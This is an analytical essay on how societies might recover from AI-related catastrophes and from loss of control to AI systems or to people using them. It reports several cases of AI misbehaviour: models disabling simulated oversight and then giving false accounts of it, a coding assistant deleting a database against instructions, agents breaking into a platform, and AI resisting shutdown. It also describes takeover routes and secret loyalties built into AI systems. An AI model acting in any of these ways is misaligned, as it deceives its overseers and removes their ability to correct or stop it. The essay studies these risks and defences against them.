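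Each missile costs money, whereas trying another route into a computer network may cost very little. But an intrusion often shows defenders which weakness to fix, so the outcome depends on whether attackers find new weaknesses faster than defenders repair them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI tools are hard to adopt in critical services because there are no standard ways to check their quality. Defenders are at a disadvantage in this respect, because attackers can use AI tools without such checks.

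Defenders can also disconnect equipment from outside networks and run it by hand. This makes the grid less efficient, but it prevents hackers abroad from operating the switches. Manual operation requires staff who know how to do the work, and a company that has relied on AI for 20 years may no longer have any.

Governments also need to know who is attacking. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants advised the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker correctly emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. A government that blamed a rival state by mistake might start a war while the real attacker continued.

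### Losing electricity and industry everywhere

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) consider a worldwide blackout, which they think could follow a coordinated cyberattack, an extreme solar storm, several nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, or a pandemic. The world stores only a few months of food, which would probably run out before industry returned. Modern harvests also depend on industry for fertiliser.

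Denkenberger and colleagues nevertheless argue that farms could feed everyone without industry. They put pre-industrial yields at about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare. Across the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, that would come to about two billion tonnes a year, or some 650 grams per person per day. This is just enough to live on if little goes to livestock or waste. Getting the food to cities would be harder. They suggest fitting ships with sails, using animals to pull cars, and moving some people closer to the farms.

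People would have to hear about such a plan before they panicked or left home. Denkenberger and colleagues propose ten large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, all with backup power, which would put 80 per cent of the world's population within about 40 kilometres of a receiver. They estimate that the radios, instructions and planning would cost about $30 million. Protecting the American grid alone against solar storms and high-altitude nuclear explosions would cost around $20 billion. The cheaper plan is largely untested, though, and nobody knows whether office workers could farm by hand well enough in their first year.

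The study's estimates of long-term harm are much weaker than its calculations about food. The researchers asked the audience at a 2018 conference of effective altruists, whose movement has a strong interest in such risks, how much a worldwide loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential. The average answer was 16 per cent, while Sandberg's own estimate averaged 7 per cent.

The poll offered only broad ranges, the highest of which was 10 to 100 per cent. Half of the respondents chose that range, and the researchers recorded each of their answers as 30 per cent. These answers account for 15 of the 16 percentage points in the average. The average would have been about 6 per cent if these respondents had all meant 10 per cent, and about 51 per cent if they had all meant 100.

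To estimate the long-term harm from losing one-tenth of the world's industry, the study uses a survey of researchers about a 10 per cent food shortage. Their average estimate was 13 per cent, more than 30 times Sandberg's estimate of 0.4 per cent for the loss of industry. These estimates differ so much that they show what some informed people fear but give little guidance on how often civilisation would fail to recover. The study does make a good case for inexpensive preparation, since even the lowest estimate implies a terrible loss.

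### An engineered pandemic

A pandemic leaves buildings and machines intact but kills people who run them. AI systems already contain a great deal of knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Early trials found that AI helped people little or no more than the internet did, but a more recent trial found that it helped substantially. Attackers would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much these obstacles would hold them back.

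The influenza pandemic of 1918 is the closest modern case to an engineered pandemic. It killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species*, but governments, railways and power companies kept working. The comparison would fail if an engineered disease were much deadlier, or if people released it in many places at once. The Black Death would then be a better guide to the number of deaths, but most medieval Europeans lived near their food and did not need electric pumps to get water.

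Fear of a pandemic could damage essential services as much as the disease itself. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how a pandemic might cause a long blackout. Workers fall ill, go into quarantine or stay home out of fear, so power companies cannot repair ordinary storm damage. Small outages spread until power stations shut down automatically, and too few staff remain to restart them. Water, fuel and food deliveries then fail as they would after a cyberattack.

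For example, a power station might have 60 qualified operators and need 24 to run safely. If the disease kills 5 per cent of them and 60 per cent of the remaining 57 stay away, only about 23 come to work and the station has to close. A disease with a fairly low death rate could therefore cause a collapse that protective equipment, and workers' trust in it, would have prevented. Governments could also train soldiers in advance to fill the most important posts.

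Unlike a blackout, a pandemic tends to spread worldwide unless people contain it. Places that keep the disease out, most likely islands, may be too small to help everyone else or too frightened to try. Outsiders can also take advantage of a weakened society. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists in the 15th and 16th centuries killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Many survivors could not rebuild on their own terms because the colonists were taking their land. Denkenberger and colleagues are unsure whether unharmed countries would help a stricken region, ignore it or conquer it.

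Human extinction would require more than a very deadly disease. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes his team's study of whether AI could cause it. They found that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it reached, but that some communities would isolate themselves. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To kill them all, an AI would have to keep acting against them after society collapsed, and in that case people would no longer be in charge.

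The best defences would slow any pandemic, however it started. They include cleaner indoor air, drugs that work against many viruses, and systems that detect a new disease early. Participants in a RAND exercise on an AI-assisted virus also proposed better biological surveillance and early warning (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

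### A nuclear war that AI helped to start

An AI system might contribute to a nuclear war by wrongly reporting an attack, or by speeding up a crisis so much that leaders have no time to check what they are told. Researchers at RAND have described six ways in which AI could cause a major war, but they think it probably won't cause one.

Hiroshima's recovery is an encouraging example of what survivors can do with a ruined city, but Hiroshima was hit by only one bomb, much smaller than most of today's, and the war ended nine days later. People and supplies could reach it from towns that were still standing. After a large nuclear war, hundreds of cities might need help at once, and many of the officials who would organise it could be dead. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere might also have disabled power grids far from any bombed city.

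A nuclear winter could turn a regional war into a worldwide disaster by ruining harvests in countries that took no part in it. *Extinction of the human species* reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than two billion people, about a quarter of humanity, could die after a war between India and Pakistan, most of them from hunger. More than five billion could die after a war between Russia and the United States, by the same estimate. Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects, and the two teams also disagree about how far the soot would spread. If Reisner's team is right, a war between India and Pakistan could remain a regional disaster.

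Trade would probably fail when people needed it most. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled the world's food trade in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* and found that many countries would lose 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports if a nuclear war reduced sunlight. A country that imports half its food would then lose a quarter to a half of its supply, before counting any failure of its own crops. It could make up part of this loss by slaughtering livestock and giving the animals' grain to people.

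Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely not cause human extinction. People live in too many places, and the bombs could not contaminate all usable farmland. The least damaged countries would still have governments, but would be much less able to deal with a pandemic or another dangerous AI system in the following years.

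### A takeover that people defeat

In the last scenario, AI systems seize control of networks, factories or weapons, and people later regain it. People might do much of the damage themselves while trying to stop the systems. Governments might disconnect large parts of the internet or destroy data centres, and Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might even cut off the world's electricity. Regaining control this way could therefore leave a country with the same shortages of water, fuel and food as a cyberattack.

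Vermeer's study helps explain why such a victory is possible but damaging. He lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. An AI that lacked the last ability would depend on human workers for electricity and spare parts. People could stop it by shutting down the power stations, but they would lose their own electricity too.

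The closest past case is probably a civil war that the government wins. On average, such wars reduced people's incomes much less than wars that the rebels won, so the precedent is fairly hopeful. It is least helpful for judging whether the fighting is over. Victors can count the rifles that a surrendering army hands over, but a copy of an AI system may remain on a computer that nobody has searched, and months without an incident would not prove that it was gone.

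The victors would also have to rebuild with less help from AI, at least until they could tell which systems were safe. A farmer who had used AI only for weather forecasts might hardly be affected, but a hospital that had let AI manage its drug supplies and staffing could struggle for months. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may help both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from one. A government that disconnects its networks to stop an AI system also loses the easiest way to coordinate repairs.

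Another danger is that the government, army or company that led the defence might take control of communications and food supplies during the emergency, with good reason, and then refuse to give it up. Most people would then have lost their say over what happened next, even though people had defeated the AI. Laws that end emergency powers on a fixed date, unless an elected parliament renews them, would reduce this danger if courts and soldiers still obeyed the law.

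Whether the damage stays regional depends largely on where the AI systems are running. If they run in a few data centres in one country, that country can shut them down and get help from other countries. But if copies have spread around the world, every country may have to disconnect at about the same time, and one that refuses could leave the systems somewhere to keep running.

### AI as an aid to rebuilding

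AI might also help people recover faster than any past society. Japan's bombed cities had no AI to plan thousands of repairs at once, find substitutes for missing parts or explain an unfamiliar machine to a new worker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems can provide some tacit knowledge and guide people through practical problems by video and sound. It discusses this ability as a danger because it could help people make weapons, but the same ability could help a young electrician whose more experienced colleagues had died.

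The benefit would vary by disaster. After a pandemic, computers would still work as long as the power stayed on, and the main obstacle might be that too little was known about the disease, so AI could help most by speeding up the search for drugs and vaccines. In a long blackout, the main obstacle would be replacing heavy equipment. Suppose a new transformer takes two months to design and order and ten months to build, test and deliver. If AI cut the first stage to a week and changed nothing else, the wait would fall from 12 months to a little over ten.

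AI systems need electricity and computer chips, so they could be unavailable when people needed them most. People can keep a smaller AI system on a computer that needs no internet connection and run it from a generator or solar panels. Attackers can do the same, and the company that made the system can't control how they use it. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. For a water company, resilience could mean keeping printed instructions and running an occasional drill without AI.

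After defeating an AI takeover, people would have to decide whether to trust AI at all. A water company might restore a city's supply in three weeks with an AI system but need three months without one. Engineers could run the system on an isolated computer and check each repair it suggested before acting on it. That would be slower than giving it control of the pumps but much faster than working without it, if the company still employed people who could recognise a bad suggestion.

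## Loss of control to AI systems or to those who command them

Unlike a fire, a dictator or an occupying army can stop people from rebuilding a city by arresting organisers, seizing savings or refusing to let residents return. An AI system that controlled a city's electricity and payments could do much the same. Survivors facing such an opponent need more than skills and materials, because it can respond to whatever they try.

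Time may not help them either. In Japan's bombed cities, ρ, the fraction of a loss that remains from one period to the next, was below 1 because people kept moving back. If a ruler spends each year's taxes on more police, people may have less freedom next year than now. In that case, ρ would be above 1 and the loss would grow.

The usual measures of recovery can miss such a loss completely. Hong Kong's population fell from about 1.6 million to about 600,000 under Japanese occupation in the Second World War, and passed its earlier level by the end of 1947. By the mid-1990s income per person was higher than in Britain, which ruled the territory. An economist who studied Hong Kong by the methods used for Hiroshima would report a full recovery. Residents also had independent courts and a fairly free press. But London chose the governor, residents first elected any legislators directly in 1991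 (18 out of 60), and they had no vote on the treaty under which Britain handed the territory to China in 1997.

### Definitions and degrees of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a case as loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a case counted if people could regain control at great cost. The new wording includes such cases, but it groups together two very different outcomes. People who regain control at extreme cost can rebuild as they would after a war, while people who cannot regain it may live indefinitely under whatever arrangement the AI systems leave them. Gruetzemacher notes that such outcomes need not involve extinction.

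Other definitions are wider. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. That arguably counts under the European definition but not under the safety report's, because the company could easily regain control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) counts any case in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, whether or not people could regain control.

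Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as extinction would be. The team read 130 works to see which outcomes researchers had in mind, and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were detailed enough for the team to estimate an economic cost, and four of those ended in human extinction.

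They plotted the 12 scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Economic cost stands in for both:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

A loss of $1.4 billion, the upper limit they use for deviation, scores 62. A loss of $55 trillion, a tenth of the amount at the top of the scale, would score 93.

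This graph has a serious weakness as a tool for judging recovery. Both axes use the same dollar figure, so it has no place for a permanent harm that costs little or a brief one that costs a great deal. A bloodless seizure of power that lasted forever while the economy grew would appear minor. Persistence also measures only whether people can stop the harm from spreading. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up. They acknowledge that economic cost may be an imperfect measure, and they leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method.

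The safety report also sets most of that subject aside. Its chapter covers active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, and distinguishes it from passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Gruetzemacher does include gradual disempowerment, as a kind of accidental loss of control. Five invented cases show how the definitions differ.

| | European code | Safety report | Stix and colleagues |
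|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant deletes a database | Covered | Not covered | Deviation |
| AI systems disable a national grid for months before people stop them | Covered | Covered | Bounded |
| AI systems escape control and kill everyone | Covered | Covered | Strict |
| People hand decisions to AI and can no longer take them back | Unclear | Passive loss, set aside | Left out |
| A general uses obedient AI systems to seize a country | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

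The last case falls outside all three definitions because somebody still controls the AI. For everyone except the general, it could be as hard to reverse as a takeover by the AI systems themselves.

### Takeover by AI systems

According to the safety report, AI systems could escape control only if they had the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and an opportunity to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop these abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 the report judged that AI systems could not yet work alone for long enough to escape control. This may soon change, because the length of the tasks they could manage had been doubling about every seven months. In July, according to the evaluation organisation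 METR, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The tendency could arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment that the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where it used to be. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In other laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. A much more capable system with a mistaken goal might resist shutdown because it could not reach the goal while switched off.

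People would lose the ability to switch the system off before they lost other means of correction, and they could lose it before any machine physically guarded the switch. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss three obstacles to relying on an off switch: AI systems may run in many places, people may depend on them, and people may not detect the problem in time. A city might be in the same position as the power company whose last manual operators had retired, and leave a suspect system running because nobody could operate the water supply without it.

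The system would depend on people too. Gruetzemacher lists five things that an advanced AI system needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. People currently build and repair all five. Making advanced chips takes thousands of specialists and supplies from many countries, so an AI system that killed or lost these specialists could not replace its hardware. As long as this is true, a strike at power stations or chip factories is another way to switch the system off.

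This is a good reason to doubt that a takeover today could last, but it weakens as robots do more of the repairs. An AI system also might not need to wait for robots before trying. It could pay workers, deceive them about whom they were working for, or threaten to cut off their food. Conquerors have long used much the same methods to govern populations whose work they needed.

### Seizure of power by a small group

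Dictators also depend on other people to arrest protesters, collect taxes and run the railways, and those people can refuse. When senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need for human cooperation. They describe three ways in which a small group might use it:

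- A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person, even when the orders are illegal.
- Somebody inside an AI company builds a secret loyalty into its systems, which armies and governments then adopt. If those systems help to design the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

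The plotters would not need to control a whole army. Davidson and his co-authors point out that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army did not intervene.

AI would also make a plot easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a coup has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If 200 people have to know, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2 per cent. If AI systems do most of the preparation and only five people know, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The systems might report the plot or refuse to take part, so it matters a great deal whether they obey the law or their commander.

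After a coup carried out with AI, strikes would fail wherever AI could do the strikers' work. Revolt would be harder because AI systems can read everyone's messages. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, could not follow everything people said, even with about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 residents. Soldiers stopped the 1991 Moscow coup by refusing orders, but that check would disappear as machines replaced soldiers.

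Only the rulers could shut the systems down, and even they might lose that ability. A dictator who seizes power, dismisses the army and relies on AI for security has few people left to check what the AI is doing. If the AI's goals turn out to differ from the dictator's, it could take power itself.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose power permanently without a coup or an AI rebellion. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American output, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whether or not it cares about them.

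If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens. A company that insists on human managers may lose customers to one that does not, and a country that keeps human officers may fear a faster enemy. Each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could likewise lose little by ignoring voters.

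Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose that people control 70 of every 100 dollars spent today. Decades later the economy is 20 times as large, and people spend 140 dollars out of 2,000. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen to 7 per cent. Most investment now serves other purposes, such as building more computers. If land and electricity are still scarce, AI companies may outbid people for them. Food and housing can then become too expensive, and relative disempowerment becomes absolute. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simple model in which wages rise for years and then collapse shortly before automation is complete, so good wages would not prove that people are safe.

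Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between companies, governments and the public can run in either direction, so governments may fail to restrain companies, and public opinion may fail to restrain governments. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay lobbyists and buy advertising. If the government taxes these companies and gives everyone an income, people are safe from poverty but depend on a government that no longer depends on them. AI may also shape culture by writing much of what people read and keeping many of them company.

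Voting and striking could remain legal while people lost control. A strike would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' work, and an election might replace the ministers but not the AI systems that draft and apply the rules. People would have no obvious moment to revolt. Because no disaster would come first, even a perfect ability to recover from disasters would not reduce the risk of losing control in this way.

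The argument assumes that people keep their influence mainly by being useful, and there is evidence against this. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments rarely cut their pensions, because they vote. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally promote dictatorship. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners and Norwegians live among workers and soldiers whom the state still needs, and that no society has ever tried to do without them. Nobody can test that answer yet, but the evidence from oil states makes it doubtful that democracy would fade merely because the government had another source of income.

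*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of loss-of-control scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI and a gradual loss of human power. A war over chip factories, a long electricity shortage or a frightening accident could interrupt both and give people time to reconsider, although a crisis can also lead governments to hand more decisions to AI.

The three routes remove means of correction in different ways.

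| | Takeover by AI systems | Seizure by a small group | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching systems off | Impossible once machines guard and repair themselves | Only the rulers can do it | Possible, but more costly each year |
| Strikes | Work while AI needs human labour | Work while the rulers need human labour | Weaken as jobs disappear |
| Votes | No effect | Cancelled or rigged | Continue, but change less |
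| Revolt | Faces machines that may control supplies | Faces constant surveillance | Has no clear target or starting point |
| Refusal by soldiers and officials | No effect once machines do the work | Disappears as AI replaces them | Fades as posts go to AI |

### Conquest and colonial rule

Conquest is a closer precedent for loss of control than bombing, because conquerors stay and defend what they have taken. Many conquered societies never regained their independence. Fazal writes in *State Death* that half the countries that existed in 1816 no longer do. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* counts 134 states in 1816. Conquest, unification and voluntary mergers reduced the number until 1912, and new states have multiplied since 1945. These counts overstate the harm, since a country that vanished in a merger may have lost nothing its people valued, but they show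 that a lost state is much less certain to return than a bombed city is to recover.

Conquered states that regained independence often did so because their conquerors were weakened or defeated. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the last of Poland among themselves in 1795. Poles revolted several times without success, and regained a state only in 1918, after the First World War brought down all three empires. They had kept their language, churches and memory of independence for 123 years, but they also needed their rulers to lose a war. If a single AI system or dictatorship controlled the whole world, no outside power would be left to defeat it.

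Colonial history suggests that subject peoples did better when their rulers needed them. Britain governed more than 300 million people in India with barely a thousand senior civil servants, and by the 1940s about half of them were Indian. Indians also filled the lower offices, drove the trains and made up most of the army. Britain was already planning to leave when some 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in February 1946, but the mutiny showed how little it could rely on Indian forces if it tried to stay. India became independent the following year.

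British settlers in Australia mostly wanted land. They used Aboriginal labour, including on cattle stations, but the colony could have managed without it. Disease and violence killed much of the Aboriginal population, and settlers soon outnumbered the survivors. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people now make up less than 4 per cent of Australians. They have the vote, but they could not win back control of the country by voting, striking or refusing to serve. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom produce and share more art than ever but have little influence over the states they live in.

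An AI system or dictator who needed land and electricity but no workers would be more like the settlers in Australia than the British in India. The comparison is loose, because disease killed many of the Aboriginal people whose land the settlers took. Being needed did not guarantee decent treatment. The planters of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, depended entirely on about half a million enslaved people and worked many of them to death. But that dependence helped the enslaved people win after they rebelled in 1791, because they could halt the plantations and vastly outnumbered the planters. They founded an independent state in 1804.

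### How long dictatorships last and how they fall

Most dictatorships since the Second World War have been temporary, but often another dictatorship followed. In 1999 the political scientist Barbara Geddes found that military regimes had lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person 15 years, and single-party regimes 23 years. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, followed 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that about half of all regime changes were from one autocracy to another.

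We need to know what brought rulers down before we can judge what AI might change. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% | Generals may have no troops of their own, but a secret loyalty could replace them |
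| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Surveillance finds organisers early, and machines do not refuse to shoot |
| Public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% | Strikes and tax refusal cost the ruler less |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% | Better protection, but also better weapons |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | No change, unless the regime gains a large military lead |

Ordinary citizens directly caused only about a fifth of these departures, and insiders caused most of the rest. A regime that faced one successful challenge every 15 years on average, in the proportions shown in the table, would face one roughly every 280 years if AI prevented every kind except foreign intervention. This estimate is crude because preventing coups might let discontent build until it broke out as an uprising, and because Svolik's count excludes leaders who left office peacefully or died in office.

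The last omission matters because AI might keep enforcing a ruler's orders after the ruler dies. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz reported in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, and that the regime survived in 92 per cent of these cases. But a dictator's death has sometimes softened the regime. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power when Stalin died in March 1953, but within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. An AI system that went on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes would prevent that kind of change.

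Even when insiders or crowds brought down a regime, much depended on the people who carried out its orders. In April 1974, junior officers tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa overthrew the dictatorship that had ruled Portugal since 1926. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 East Germans marched past armed police, who did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. They attribute the difference partly to soldiers and officials changing sides, which is more likely when campaigners are not shooting at them. If machines replaced the soldiers, peaceful protest would lose much of this advantage.

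Past rulers who relied on oil revenue still depended on their workers, as Iran shows. The Shah's government received most of its revenue from oil, but oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978 and for a time cut production by more than two-thirds. A few months later the Shah was gone. Automated oil fields and an automated army would have made him much safer.

### The lock-in argument

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman go further in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to keep a set of values or a form of government in place for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument has five main premises:

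1. AI systems become able to do nearly all the work that people do, including research, policing and administration.
2. Computers can preserve an exact record of somebody's goals for as long as there are computers. The record could include a complete AI system, or perhaps a digital copy of a human brain, that can apply the goals to new cases.
3. Engineers can make AI systems that pursue those goals faithfully, and can replace any system that drifts with a fresh copy.
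4. An institution run by such systems has no ageing leaders, rival generals or discontented workers who might bring it down from within.
5. The institution is strong enough to defeat every outside rival, either because it has conquered them or because the world's main powers agreed to create and defend it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution would be possible, but they do not claim that anyone will build one. The values it preserved might be good or bad.

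The second premise is the easiest to defend. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, and each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption every year. Each year a computer compares the copies and corrects any digit that differs in one of them. A digit is lost only if it is corrupted in two copies in the same year, which has a probability of about three in a trillion. No scripture or constitution has had such protection, and more copies would lower the probability further.

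But an exact record does not settle what to do in circumstances its author never imagined. Americans have kept the text of their constitution but have changed their minds about what it requires. Preserving the interpreter along with the text would help. However, an AI system that never learned could not run a changing world, and one that kept learning might come to interpret its goals differently. The institution could let some systems learn while unchanging copies checked their decisions, though it is unclear whether those copies could understand decisions made a million years later.

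The third premise is the most doubtful today, because nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A system that ended up with some other stable goal could still cause lock-in if it had the power to defend that goal. Lock-in is unlikely if the goals of AI systems keep changing, or if no system becomes much stronger than the rest.

Very long survival also requires the danger of overthrow to keep shrinking. A regime with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of falling each year would last 1,000 years on average, but it would have a 99.995 per cent chance of falling within 10,000 years. Now suppose that the chance of falling is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chance of surviving for ever is then:

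0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81 per cent

Past regimes did not grow more secure indefinitely, because new leaders, inventions and foreign enemies kept creating new dangers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman in effect claim that an AI-run institution could eliminate these sources of danger one by one. Their argument is strongest for a world government that has already invented almost everything it could use. It is weaker for a regime in one country, or for the first years of a world government, when people might still know how to run things themselves and remember doing it.

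### Rivals, reversals and the proof of permanence

Many companies and governments have AI systems, and these might obstruct a system that tried to take over. A company about to lose its customers or servers to such a system would have strong reason to defend itself with its own AI. This makes a sudden takeover harder, but the defence would fail if the rival systems cooperated or shared the same flaw. The safety report notes that some researchers worry about both possibilities but that evidence is still limited.

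Rivalry among the strong does not always protect the weak either. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to disappear because each rival fears that the other will take the territory first. Competing AI systems might likewise seize the land, power stations and factories that people depend on, to keep them from one another. But during the Cold War, several poor countries obtained aid from both the United States and the Soviet Union by threatening each that they would side with the other. People could similarly gain from competition between AI systems if they still had something to offer.

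Societies can also take back powers they have given away. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Britain shared much of its law-making with its European partners for 47 years, then left the European Union in 2020 after a referendum. It could leave because it still had its own parliament, courts and civil servants, and because the other members accepted the result. A country that had closed its ministries and trained no new civil servants would find leaving far harder, even if nobody tried to stop it.

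Reversal also costs a country more when others do not follow. If AI managers raise a country's output by 30 per cent and every country uses them, a country that returns to human managers gives up almost a quarter of its income, and its army may fall behind those of its neighbours. Voters might accept that loss after a scandal, or if several countries agreed to act together, but they would be less likely to accept it to avoid a danger that nobody could point to.

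The people living under Greaves's imagined dictatorship could not tell that it was permanent, and they would learn little by waiting. Suppose they at first think the regime has a 10 per cent chance of being permanent and, if it is not permanent, a 0.5 per cent chance of falling each year. A regime that is not permanent would then have a 61 per cent chance of surviving a century. If the regime is still there after 100 years, they should raise their estimate of the chance that it is permanent only to about 15 per cent.

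The uncertainty weakens confident claims on both sides. Every dictatorship that people once thought eternal has either fallen or is too recent to judge, but all of them depended on human soldiers and workers, so their record provides little evidence about a regime that does not. Testing the means of correction while they still exist would provide more useful evidence. Tests could show, for instance, whether engineers can run the power stations without AI and whether a machine would carry out an illegal order that soldiers refused.

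## Rebuilding and facing the same danger again

A society that recovers everything it lost also recovers the ability to build dangerous AI. Suppose a nuclear war destroys every advanced chip factory, and people rebuild the industry 300 years later. They then have to work out how to control very capable AI systems, a problem their ancestors may already have solved. If they fail, the recovery has only postponed a permanent loss.

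MacAskill uses the term catastrophic setback for a disaster that returns civilisation to the technology of at least 100 years earlier. He uses Sisyphus risk to mean the extra existential risk from having to develop advanced AI again. The name comes from the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever.

### The arithmetic of a second attempt

In MacAskill's model, the first attempt to develop advanced AI has a probability *p* of ending in existential catastrophe. If people survive it, there is a probability *q* that a later disaster causes a catastrophic setback and their descendants have to try again. The simplest version allows only one setback and makes the second attempt as dangerous as the first:

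total risk = p + (1 − p) × q × p

The last term is the chance that people survive the first attempt, suffer a setback and then fail on the second attempt. If *p* and *q* are both 10 per cent, the first attempt ends in catastrophe in 100 of 1,000 possible histories. Of the other 900, 90 include a setback, and in nine of those the second attempt ends in catastrophe. The total is 109 catastrophes, or 10.9 per cent.

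Civilisation might also suffer several setbacks. Each one puts people back where they started, so their chance of eventual catastrophe is the same as it was at the beginning. If *E* is that chance, then:

E = p + (1 − p) × q × E

Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives:

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

If both probabilities are 10 per cent, this is 0.1 / 0.91, or about 11.0 per cent. Third and later attempts add only about a tenth of a percentage point because so few histories include more than one setback.

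The second attempt could also be safer or more dangerous than the first. The table keeps *p* and *q* at 10 per cent and includes at most one setback.

| Risk on the second attempt | Added by the second attempt | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 points | 10.45% |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 10.9% |
| 20% | 1.8 points | 11.8% |

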